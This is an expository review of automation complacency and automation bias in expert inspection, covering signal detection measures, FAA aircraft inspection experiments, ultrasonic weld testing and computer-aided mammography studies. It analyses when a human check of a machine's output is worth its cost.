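# Automation complacency and cognitive outsourcing in expert inspection and measurement

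## What inspectors do and what it means to stop checking

Automation complacency is the habit of checking a machine's work less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. It is a particular concern in jobs that consist of checking. Aircraft inspectors, radiologists, baggage screeners, forensic examiners and metrologists (specialists in measurement) examine an object or image and take responsibility for a finding. Increasingly, software produces its own finding before they begin.

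At a power plant, for example, a mechanised scanner might run an ultrasonic probe along a pipe weld and record the echoes. Software then goes through the recording and lists six flaws, with the position and length of each, and an inspector has to sign the list. By signing, the inspector confirms that the six flaws are real and that the rest of the weld has nothing worth reporting. The inspector can check the six flaws in a few minutes because the list shows where to look. Checking the rest of the weld would mean going through the whole recording again, which is the work the plant bought the software to save.

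The example comes from non-destructive testing (NDT), which uses ultrasound, X-rays, eddy currents or other means to look for flaws in a component without damaging it. The two claims were checked unequally even before the software. Enkvist, Edland and Svenson (1999), in *Human Factors Aspects of Non-Destructive Testing in the Nuclear Power Context*, a review for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, observe that a plant will almost certainly double-check a reported flaw before acting on it, but rarely double-checks a report that there is none. A missed crack stays hidden until a later inspection finds it or the part leaks or breaks, which may take years, so an inspector who signs too readily will usually hear nothing about it.

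### Search and decision

Inspection has two stages, search and decision. During search, the inspector scans the object until something stands out (an "indication") or further looking no longer seems worth the time. During decision, the inspector examines the indication more closely, compares it with a standard and judges whether it is a fault. An inspector can miss a fault at either stage, by never noticing it or by noticing it and dismissing it as a scratch.

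The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) gives detailed measurements of both stages in aircraft inspection. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories gave twelve experienced airline inspectors ten tasks on a Boeing 737 and on test panels. One task was to find 117 cracks growing out from under rivet heads. The researchers filmed this task and used the film to tell the stages apart. An inspector who noticed something paused and moved the flashlight or their head to get another view, while one who noticed nothing went on to the next rivet.

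The eleven inspectors with usable footage located 44 to 69 percent of the indications. Most of them judged those indications well, though one dismissed more than half of the real cracks among them. The chance of reporting a crack is roughly the chance of locating it times the chance of then judging it correctly, so inspectors can have similar scores for different reasons. Inspector 7 located 53 percent of the cracks and dismissed none of them, for an overall rate of 53 percent. Inspector 1 located 69 percent but reported only 73 percent of those, for an overall rate of 51 percent. If a machine marked every crack and both inspectors judged cracks as before, Inspector 7 would report all of them and Inspector 1 would report 73 percent.

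Automated tools now do different parts of this work. Some do part of the searching by marking suspicious places on an image, and others do part of the deciding by proposing a grade. The software at the power plant has done both, so the inspector's signature adds something only if the inspector repeats part of that work.

### Measuring detection

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements from noisy evidence, distinguishes four outcomes. Reporting a real fault is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a fault in a sound item is a false alarm (NDT inspectors say "false call"), and passing a sound item is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of faults that the inspector reports, and the false alarm rate, FA, is the share of sound items that the inspector reports as faulty. A hit rate means little on its own, because anyone can reach 100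 percent by reporting every item as faulty.

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, explain the model behind the usual measures. Every item gives the inspector some amount of evidence for a fault. Faulty items give more on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the inspector reports a fault whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Two formulas separate the inspector's ability from the position of that threshold:

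d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average evidence from faulty items and the average evidence from sound ones. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold, which is positive when the inspector is reluctant to report a fault and negative when the inspector is ready to report one.

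Inspector 1 had a hit rate of 0.51 and a false alarm rate of 0.02 on the filmed rivets. The z values are 0.03 and −2.05, so d' is 2.08 and c is 1.01. This inspector had fair sensitivity but was markedly reluctant to call a crack. The model predicts that the inspector would have had 85 percent hits and 15 percent false alarms with the same skill and a threshold lowered until c was 0. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how serious each error is. In this experiment a false alarm was fairly minor, because the inspectors often said they would ask for an eddy-current check before anyone repaired anything.

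The model assumes that the evidence from faulty items varies as much as the evidence from sound ones, and in baggage screening this appears to be wrong. Sterchi and colleagues compared 31 professional screeners under normal instructions and under instructions to report more liberally. Measured d' fell under the liberal instructions, although the screeners' ability had not changed. An alternative measure, d_a, which allows for greater variation among bags with prohibited items, stayed constant. If the same correction held for rivets, which nobody has shown, Inspector 1 would reach only 74 percent hits at 15 percent false alarms, and measured d' would drop from 2.08 to 1.67 with no loss of skill. So a lower d' after a machine is introduced is weak evidence that people have become worse at detecting faults, because they may only have become more willing to report them.

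### Terms for relying on a machine

An aid is any machine or software that gives an expert a mark, grade, ranking, value or draft report. Verification means examining the underlying object, image or data to check the aid's output.

Complacency means checking a tool's output less than its error rate and the consequences of an error warrant. An inspector who only spot-checks the results of a tool that misses one flaw in twenty on reactor welds is probably complacent, but the same spot checks would not be complacent if the tool almost never erred and an error would do no damage. An observer who doesn't know the tool's error rate can't tell complacency from a sensible use of time.

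Automation bias is the use of a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can occur even in someone who looks at the evidence. The inspector at the power plant may go to the third flaw on the list, see an ambiguous echo and call it a crack because the software did. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, notes that researchers had typically treated complacency and automation bias as separate, and it proposes a common explanation based on attention. Cognitive outsourcing goes further than either, because the expert hands the judgement to an external aid and stops forming their own.

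An omission error is missing a fault because the aid did not report it, such as a seventh flaw missing from the list. A commission error is accepting something false because the aid reported it, such as an echo from the shape of the weld that the software lists as a crack. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues connect incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. The match is loose, since an inspector can also accept a false flaw just by not looking at it.

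Inspectors can also rely on a machine too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. In a single case, misuse means relying on an aid when it is wrong, and disuse means rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the condition is when they set the alarm. Prevalence, the share of inspected items that contain what the inspector is looking for, strongly affects what share of flags are false. If one weld in 1,000 has a flaw, a tool that catches every flaw and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound welds will produce about fifty false flags for each real one. An inspector who starts dismissing flags is reacting to experience, but may also dismiss the real one.

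In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer also distinguished compliance, which is following the aid when it signals a fault, from reliance, which in this narrower sense is following it when it signals none. An inspector who signs off the six listed flaws is complying with the aid, and is also relying on it if they leave the rest of the weld unexamined.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, measured reliance and compliance as shifts in c. Compliance was how far a red cue lowered a person's threshold from its level without cues, and reliance was how far a green cue raised it. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, with and without cues. When one red cue in four was wrong, the students showed no reliance on the green cues, although nine green cues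 in ten were right. How often the green cues were right made no significant difference to compliance with the red ones.

The students also used the cues too little. In the groups with the more accurate cues, d' was 0.88 and 1.18 in the two blocks without cues and 2.05 and 2.39 in the two blocks with them. Someone who had ignored the pictures and followed the cue every time would have scored 3.03. This disuse is evidence against the assumption that people always rely too heavily on a good aid. It is uncertain how far the result applies to expert inspection. The students were novices, half of their pictures contained the target, and they learned after every picture whether they had been right, whereas an inspector of reactor welds seldom encounters a flaw and seldom finds out about a missed one.

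### Delegation that does no harm

Experts have always handed work to instruments. An engineer who measures a shaft with a gauge gives up no judgement worth keeping, and would do worse by eye. The requests for eddy-current checks in the FAA experiment were sensible for the same reason. In an earlier trial on the same panels, a typical eddy-current inspection detected 90 percent of cracks about 0.10 inch long. By eye, the best of the twelve inspectors reached that rate only at 0.16 inch, and the worst at 0.91 inch.

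In such cases the inspector chooses the rivet, uses the instrument for a narrow measurement, knows roughly what readings are plausible, and still decides what the reading means for the aircraft. Somebody has also calibrated the instrument, so its errors are known. Delegation becomes outsourcing when the output supplies the judgment that the inspector signs for and the inspector has no independent view that could conflict with it. A practical test is whether the inspector could name something in the raw data that would lead them to reject the output.

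The distinction is less clear in practice, partly because employers do not always want independent judgement. Enkvist and colleagues interviewed NDT operators who were convinced that the written procedure could not find every flaw and that it wrongly classed some echoes as harmless geometry. Such an operator might adjust the result. The reviewers considered this "not at all desirable", since a procedure is meant to lead two operators to the same result. They did accept that an operator who has followed the procedure and still has ambiguous information may look for more. An inspector checking software needs at least that much freedom, or they can do little except confirm its result.

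### What a second look is worth

For missed faults, the value of a human check depends on one quantity, the chance that the human misses a fault which the machine has already missed:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(human misses, given that the machine missed)

Suppose the software misses 5 percent of faults and the inspector misses 10 percent. Out of 1,000 faults, the software misses 50. If the inspector's misses are independent of the software's, the inspector misses 10 percent of those 50, so 5 faults (0.5 percent) escape. If the inspector catches only half of what the software missed, 25 faults (2.5 percent) escape, five times as many.

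An organisation could easily fail to notice the difference. Together, the inspector and the software still miss fewer faults (25) than the software alone (50) or the inspector alone (100). The inspector's record also looks excellent, because the inspector has confirmed the 950 faults on the software's lists and found 25 more, which is 97.5 percent of the total. The weakness shows only in the 50 faults that the software missed, and someone can count those only by knowing where they are. A supervisor can arrange this with seeded faults, for example, by placing known faults or known machine errors in the work to test whether the inspector catches them.

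Not every shortfall from the 0.5 percent figure is due to complacency, though. The human and the machine tend to miss the same faults because the same faults are hard for both to detect. Small flaws are harder to detect than large ones by any method. In ultrasonic testing, Enkvist and colleagues explain, the echoes that reveal a crack's height are typically only marginally stronger than the background noise. Software working from the same recording has to rely on the same faint echoes.

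A made-up example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose nine in ten faults are easy to find and one in ten is hard. The software misses 1 percent of the easy faults and 41 percent of the hard ones, or 5 percent overall. The inspector misses 5 percent of the easy faults and 55 percent of the hard ones, or 10 percent overall. The inspector works with full attention and never sees the software's answer, and within each group the inspector's misses are independent of the software's. The software and the inspector both miss 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.55 = 0.023, or 2.3 percent of all faults. The inspector therefore misses 46 percent of the faults the software misses, even though complacency plays no part.

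The fair measure of complacency is therefore the percentage of the machine's misses that inspectors overlook after seeing its answer, minus the percentage of the same faults they overlook without seeing it. In the example, only inspectors' misses beyond 46 percent would count. The formula also leaves out the other purpose of a human check, rejecting the machine's false alarms. This is usually easier because the machine has already shown the inspector where to look.

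### Inspectors without machines

The comparison also needs an accurate figure for unaided work, which is often poor. In the rivet task, the twelve airline inspectors reported between 22 and 77 of the 117 cracks, and seven reported fewer than half. Each made between 2 and 40 false calls at 382 sound sites. Many of the cracks were short, and the FAA researchers cautioned that a given flaw might be well within the size that maintenance programmes allow for, so the numbers don't measure danger to passengers. In NDT, Enkvist and colleagues cite a comparison in which operators found 37.6 percent of flaws without help and 47.1 percent with clear instructions.

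An inspector's search can narrow even without a machine. The Sandia observers watched one inspector look for a crack that he knew from experience to be at a certain spot. He fetched a magnifying glass to look for it and missed a plainly visible crack, an inch and a half long, three inches above. They saw several more instances of this "tunnel vision". However, they judged that knowing an aircraft's usual trouble spots helped more than it harmed, and one inspector credited a diagram on his job card with leading him to a partly hidden crack that seven of the twelve inspectors missed. Prior information can both help and harm the same person on the same day, whether it comes from memory, paper or software.

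A general figure for human reliability cannot be used as the baseline, because performance varies so much with the task. The inspectors who did well on rivets did not reliably do well on tie-clips, which are small structural parts inside the fuselage. Inspectors found between 12 and 21 of the 24 cracked tie-clips. Many workplaces have no figure of their own. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports an experiment that Sandia ran on parts for nuclear weapons because, after about a century of research on visual inspection, nobody had established how reliable it was for those parts.

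## Why checking declines when a machine is usually right

Few workplaces know how well their inspectors would do without the machine, but an experiment can measure this by including a group that works without one. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simple flight simulator, half with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and half with only the gauges. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that there were 80 volunteers and that the researchers told both groups the gauges were 100 percent reliable. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to report an event that the gauges showed, students with the computer noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it.

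The students with the computer missed 41 percent of these events, and the others missed 3 percent. Both groups had the same gauges, so hard-to-read gauges can't explain the difference of 38 percentage points. Some students also followed the computer's recommendations when the gauges contradicted them. They stopped using instruments in front of them that they had been given every reason to trust. The gap could well be smaller in a real cockpit, because the participants were students and their errors had no consequences for them.

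### Attention goes to other work

In their 2010 review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey explain the decline as a change in where people direct their attention. Their model begins with "complacency potential", a person's readiness to check less. This readiness grows when a machine is reliable and consistent. It also depends on how much the person trusts technology and on their state at the time, such as how tired they are.

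Readiness has little effect while the person has nothing else to do. When other tasks compete, the person shifts attention to them from the raw data behind the machine's output. They may look elsewhere, or they may keep looking at the data but take in little of it. The latter would explain how someone can look straight at a contradictory gauge and still follow the machine. If the machine fails at that moment, the person may miss a fault it didn't report (an omission error) or act on one it reported wrongly (a commission error). In the model, both errors come from the same lapse in attention.

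When a person checks less, usually nothing bad happens, because the machine was right. The person has saved effort with no visible harm and becomes more willing to check less next time, a loop that Parasuraman and Manzey liken to learned carelessness. Noticing a failure makes the person check more, at least for a while. The inspector at the power plant gets very little of that corrective feedback.

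Much of the model's support comes from a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. People steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system's reliability was constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and varied over time for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant.

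Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that an inspector with only one scan to read may still rely too much on the machine. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, screened 890 papers and reviewed the 40 that met their criteria, six of them from health care. They found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically when the task was diagnosis rather than monitoring and the machine's answer was hard to verify. Both competing work and the difficulty of the evidence may draw attention away from the evidence.

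### Long runs without an error

Suppose a machine makes one error in 500 outputs. Someone who checks 500 of them has a 37 percent chance of finding no errors. In that person's experience, the machine would always have been right, but 500 correct outputs justify only limited trust. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, they are still compatible with an error rate of about 1 in 170.

People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for a target among other objects on a screen. When half of the displays contained a target, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets. When only one display in 100 contained a target, they missed 30 percent and gave up searching sooner.

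Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar gap among professionals in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They added mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's ordinary screening work a few at a time, so cancer remained rare overall. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a separate session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

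None of these people had a machine's answer in front of them, but it is reasonable to infer that the result applies to automation, because a machine makes the faults a checker is looking for rarer. If one item in 100 has a fault and the software misses 5 percent of faults, a checker reviewing the items it passed will encounter a fault in roughly one of every 2,000. Improving the software makes the remaining faults rarer still, and probably harder to catch.

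In signal detection terms, rarity seems mainly to raise the threshold, c, and to leave sensitivity, d', much as it was. Some of that shift is sensible. A checker who wants to keep the total cost of errors low should report a fault only when the evidence is more likely to come from a faulty item than from a sound one by a factor of at least

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

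where p is the prevalence. With a prevalence of 1 in 500 and equal costs, the factor is 499. The best threshold is the natural logarithm of this factor divided by d'. For Inspector 1 in the FAA experiment, whose d' was 2.08, that gives a c of 2.99, at which the inspector would report fewer than 3 percent of real faults. If a miss cost 499 times as much as a false alarm, the best c would be 0 and the inspector would report 85 percent. A high miss rate for rare faults is therefore compatible with a careful checker. It points to complacency only when a miss is so costly that the checker ought to have used a lower threshold, as would surely be true of reactor welds.

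### The effort of checking

Some outputs are harder to check than others. A pilot can compare a computer's warning with a gauge at a glance, while an inspector who doubts a reported crack may need to compare echoes from several angles with the drawing of the weld. Lyell and Coiera call this difficulty verification complexity, and they suggest that the mental load of checking explains the bias they found in single tasks. Their evidence is a pattern across very different experiments, few of which reported a statistical comparison with a group working without automation.

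A study of computer prescribing provides more direct evidence about what people look at. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) recorded how people used drug references as they prescribed, with and without software that warned of unsafe prescriptions. People spent a smaller share of their time on the references when they had the software. When the software's advice was wrong, fewer people opened the relevant reference than when they had no software. Less viewing was associated with more omission and commission errors.

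*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, another report on the same experiment, found that faulty software raised omission errors by 24.5 to 33.3 percent, depending on the condition. Making the task more complex or interrupting people had no effect on either type of error, though both should have mattered if mental load were the main cause. When the software warned people correctly, they made far fewer prescribing errors.

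Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of making it more work to object to a machine's answer. They recruited 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the workers only had to reject a wrong figure, and the other half also had to enter the right one.

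Workers who had to enter a correction accepted more of the wrong figures, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics and time on the task. So the extra work made people more reluctant to reject a figure without making them less accurate overall. It may have helped some of them, since a worker who looks for the right figure can discover that the suggestion was correct. The same reluctance would be a serious problem in a job where accepting an error does far more harm than questioning a correct answer.

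Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, so lack of motivation doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Nor did it matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, although three figures are far too few to test the effect of months of good results. The type of error mattered much more. Workers corrected 82 percent of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31 percent of those that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. Workers who missed the second kind may have checked as hard as they could but lacked the knowledge to spot the error.

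Workers with a favourable view of AI in general accepted more wrong figures, and more sceptical workers were more accurate. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's idea that some people are more inclined to trust machines to begin with. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so its results don't show which errors the suggestions caused and which the workers would have made anyway.

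### Confidence that stands in for evidence

A machine's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the output is right, so nine in ten outputs marked "90 percent" should be correct. But a checker can't tell where to look from calibration alone. Suppose software grades 1,000 items and gets 20 wrong. If it displays 98 percent for every grade, it is perfectly calibrated, but a checker with time for 100 items has to pick them at random and will examine two of the errors on average. If it instead displays 99.5 percent for 900 items and 84.5 percent for the other 100, it is still calibrated, and a checker who examines those 100 will find 15 or 16 of the errors among them.

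People may take a machine's inflated display of confidence, or its assured tone, as evidence that it is right. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with how often the answers were right. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence.

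Hedged wording had a similar benefit in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with the help of AI-generated search results. Phrases like the one in the title made people less likely to agree with the system and more accurate in their own answers. The participants in both studies were laypeople, who had little besides the wording to judge by, whereas an inspector can go back to the scan.

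A professional background may not be enough, however. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which Ong and colleagues gave clinicians difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. The clinicians felt more confident with the AI and found the work easier, even when they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. This is a problem for checking because people tend to look again when they feel unsure.

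Claims people hear about a machine before using it can also mislead them. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), researchers told participants that an AI model was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases that matched the claim, but the model was only 66.5 percent accurate on the test cases. They wanted participants to anchor on the model's answer, meaning to start from it and adjust too little. They allowed between 10 and 25 seconds for each decision. Beck and colleagues cite the work as evidence that anchoring is stronger when time is short. The study doesn't show how much the false claim contributed, because the researchers varied the time allowed rather than the claim.

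Even a usually accurate confidence figure can be wrong on unfamiliar material. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a normally reliable system may confidently predict a low risk of cancer from an image unlike those it was trained on, leaving a busy clinician no obvious reason to question the result. Displayed confidence can help when it changes with the evidence. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) list updated confidence levels among the things that reduce the bias. Some systems go further and decline to answer doubtful cases.

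### When a check pays

A check takes time whether or not the machine was wrong. On average, it pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose the machine makes one error in 500 outputs, the checker catches 80 percent of errors, and a check takes two minutes. The checker then needs 625 checks on average to catch one error, which takes 1,250 minutes, or about 21 hours. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error would do more harm than losing 21 hours of work. It wastes time if the error would only send a cheap part to scrap, but is worth many times the time it takes if the error would leave a dangerous crack in a reactor weld.

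Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how well it is done. If long runs without errors have reduced the checker's chance of catching an error from 80 to 30 percent, an uncaught error must waste more than 3,333 minutes for checking to save time on average. A manager who measured the results of these half-hearted checks might conclude that checking is pointless and allow less time for it. Checkers also sometimes overrule correct outputs. If a checker who still catches 80 percent of errors overrules one in every 100 correct outputs, and each mistake takes an hour to fix, the break-even loss rises from 1,250 to about 1,620 minutes.

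Checking can also be worthwhile for the organisation but not for the checker. Suppose the organisation loses 10,000 minutes of work to each undetected error. Each two-minute check then saves it an average of 16 minutes. The checker would face a penalty equivalent to 2,400 minutes, a forty-hour week, but only if someone traced the error back, which happens one time in four. The checker's expected loss from an undetected error is therefore 600 minutes, so each two-minute check saves the checker just under one minute on average. A checker who considers only this calculation will skip the check, and a daily quota makes skipping more tempting.

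Tracing every error would raise the checker's saving to almost four minutes a check, enough to make checking worthwhile. But accountability may not increase checking in practice. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots flew simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by looking back through the results, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

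### Moray's objection

If checking can take more effort than it is worth, someone who checks very little may be doing the right thing. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machinery, made this objection in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003). An operator can't watch every instrument at once, he argued, so the best policy is to look at each one only as often as its behaviour requires, which is rarely for a very reliable system. Even an operator who follows this policy will sometimes be looking elsewhere when such a system fails. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often.

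This is a strong objection to reading the 1993 experiment as proof of complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people detected, and a lower detection rate doesn't establish that people looked less often than they should have. The objection is weaker against the 1999 experiment, because checking the gauges was evidently feasible. Students without the computer read the same gauges and caught 97 percent of events. But students lost nothing by missing an event, so checking may not have been worth the effort to them. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that the computer reduced checking than that this reduction was a mistake.

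Moray's argument is about how often people look, and it does not justify following the machine after looking at contradictory evidence. It also depends on the operator knowing the error rate, which may change. Suppose a new batch of components raises a machine's error rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 20. A checker who examines every output and catches 80 percent of errors will take about 25 outputs, on average, to catch an error. A checker who examines one output in ten will take about 250, by which time the machine will have made 12 or 13 errors. Sparse checking is reasonable if the machine is stable and its errors have minor consequences, but it is slow to reveal a change in the error rate.

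### Experts on their own tasks

Many of these experiments used students or online workers, and expertise may offer some protection. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared 37 studies of people who used AI to interpret data and make decisions. Many studies in this area have found automation bias, while others have found little or none, and the results are also mixed on whether domain experts show it. Ziadeh and Knoche observe that these experts can often decide from the raw data, so they rely less on the system's explanation of a given recommendation.

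This may help because experts are better at checking and so have more reason to do it. If 1 in 500 outputs is wrong, a check is worthwhile for an expert who takes 30 seconds and catches 95 percent of errors when a missed error would lose at least 263 minutes. For the slower checker, the threshold is 1,250 minutes.

Expertise gives only partial protection, if any. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* reports an experiment in which radiologists trusted AI advice on X-rays less than physicians with less X-ray experience did. The researchers were concerned that the less experienced physicians couldn't effectively filter out inaccurate advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence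 use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong answers, and *Black Box Warning* mentions radiologists who misclassified mammograms after suggestions from a supposed AI. The pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested were also experts. When they later described their decisions, they tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared, and a pilot with such a memory would have no reason to suspect they had skipped a check.

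Ziadeh and Knoche also name insufficient testing with the intended users as one of the field's main problems, so any claim that experts are less prone to the bias than laypeople rests on limited evidence. Studies are also hard to compare because of how researchers count errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, counts a case as automation bias when the participant's initial estimate was right but the AI's estimate and the participant's final one were both wrong. It then divides the number of these cases by the total number of AI-assisted estimates. If a machine made one error in 500 estimates, experts who accepted every error would score at most 0.2 percent on this measure. Dividing instead by the number of cases in which the machine was wrong and the expert was initially right would give 100 percent.

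## When the machine marks where to look

The simplest help a machine can give an inspector is a mark on an image. Software analyses a mammogram, brain scan or suitcase X-ray and draws a box around each place that might matter. The expert then decides what is in each box.

A box draws the expert's attention, as intended, but an expert who goes from box to box may look less carefully at the rest of the image. The expert may also treat a missing box as an all-clear. If software that usually finds cancer has marked nothing on a mammogram, a faint shadow that would otherwise have led to further tests may seem harmless. The first effect weakens the search and the second raises the threshold for reporting a fault, so either can cause an omission error.

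### What a missing mark is worth

A missing mark deserves some weight. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 women have breast cancer, and that software puts at least one mark on 90 percent of their mammograms and on 75 percent of everyone else's. The chance that a marked mammogram belongs to a woman with cancer is then 1 in 167, little more than the 1 in 200 for any mammogram. For an unmarked one, the chance is about 1 in 500, so when software marks this freely, a missing mark changes the odds more than a mark does.

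Even so, a missing mark should seldom outweigh something the radiologist can see. Suppose the radiologist notices a shadow that is 50 times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. Without software, the chance of cancer would be 20 percent. If the software left the mammogram unmarked, the chance would still be 9 percent, assuming the shadow is equally strong evidence in unmarked mammograms. Radiologists routinely recall women for further tests on weaker evidence, and in American screening only about 4 percent of recalled women turn out to have cancer. The five women with cancer whose mammograms have no mark depend entirely on the radiologist's search.

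### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) measured what happens to such cancers. Computer-aided detection was the first generation of marking software in breast screening. The product they used is no longer in use, but the experiment is still unusually direct because the researchers knew exactly which cancers the software had missed.

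The researchers assembled 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included many cases where the software had failed. In the 30 cancer cases, the software had marked the cancer in 10, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9. Twenty British film readers, most of them radiologists, read the mammograms with the marks. All of them had used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, and nobody told them that it would do worse this time. They did so badly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same films without the software.

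| What the software did | Cancers recalled by readers with the marks | Cancers recalled by readers without them |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

The readers with the software overlooked 61 percent of the 20 cancers it had missed, and the readers without it overlooked 43 percent of the same cancers. The fair measure of complacency is the difference, 18 percentage points. Much of the poor performance came from the cancers being hard to detect, and without the second group it would have been attributed to the software.

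Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers reviewed the films knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their comments to class six cancers as probably undetectable. Excluding those six cancers hardly changed the gap. Readers with the software recalled 33 percent of the remaining unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54 percent.

A more serious weakness is that the two groups were different people, and the researchers couldn't assign them at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Converting the percentages to z values gives some idea of how much this matters. The group with the software was less inclined to recall both kinds of marked cancer and the healthy cases, by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, which could be an effect of the software or just a difference between the groups.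 For unmarked cancers the gap was 0.71. A general reluctance of 0.38, the gap for unmarked healthy cases, would have lowered the recall of unmarked cancers from 46 to about 32 percent. The rest of the fall, to 21 percent, seems specific to cancers without a mark.

Alberdi and colleagues recorded the readers' decisions but not their eye movements, so they could only infer what the readers had done. Some readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks. Others may have noticed something, seen that the software had not marked it, and decided it was harmless. These readers would have been using the software to help with diagnosis, which its makers never designed it to do.

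The readers' trust had some basis in experience. In the earlier trial, at most a quarter of the unmarked cases in any set had been cancers, compared with a third in the new set. Few readers seem to have noticed the change. Ten returned a questionnaire afterwards, and four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer seemed distracting, although the new set had fewer correct marks on cancers.

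### Readers who gained and readers who lost

In that earlier trial, fifty readers each read 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the software's marks and once without. The trial found no significant effect on their average accuracy. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, re-analysed the data to see whether the average hid opposite effects on different readers.

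They scored each reader's skill by adding sensitivity (the share of cancers recalled) to specificity (the share of healthy cases passed) and subtracting one, using only the readings without software. They scored each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it. With the marks, the 44 less skilled readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six most skilled readers found 40 percent of the 15 harder cancers without the marks and 14.5 percentage points fewer with them. The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only 4 of the harder ones, so it gave the best readers little help with the cancers they might have needed help finding.

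This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers decided how to separate skilled from less skilled readers, and easy from hard cancers, after seeing where the effects lay. The larger effect rests on about 90 decisions by six people. Those six were the top scorers without the software, so they may have been lucky in that session and scored lower in the other for that reason alone, although Povyakalo and colleagues considered this unlikely. They also found no significant effect when they divided the cancers by whether the marks were correct, where an effect of the marks should be clearest.

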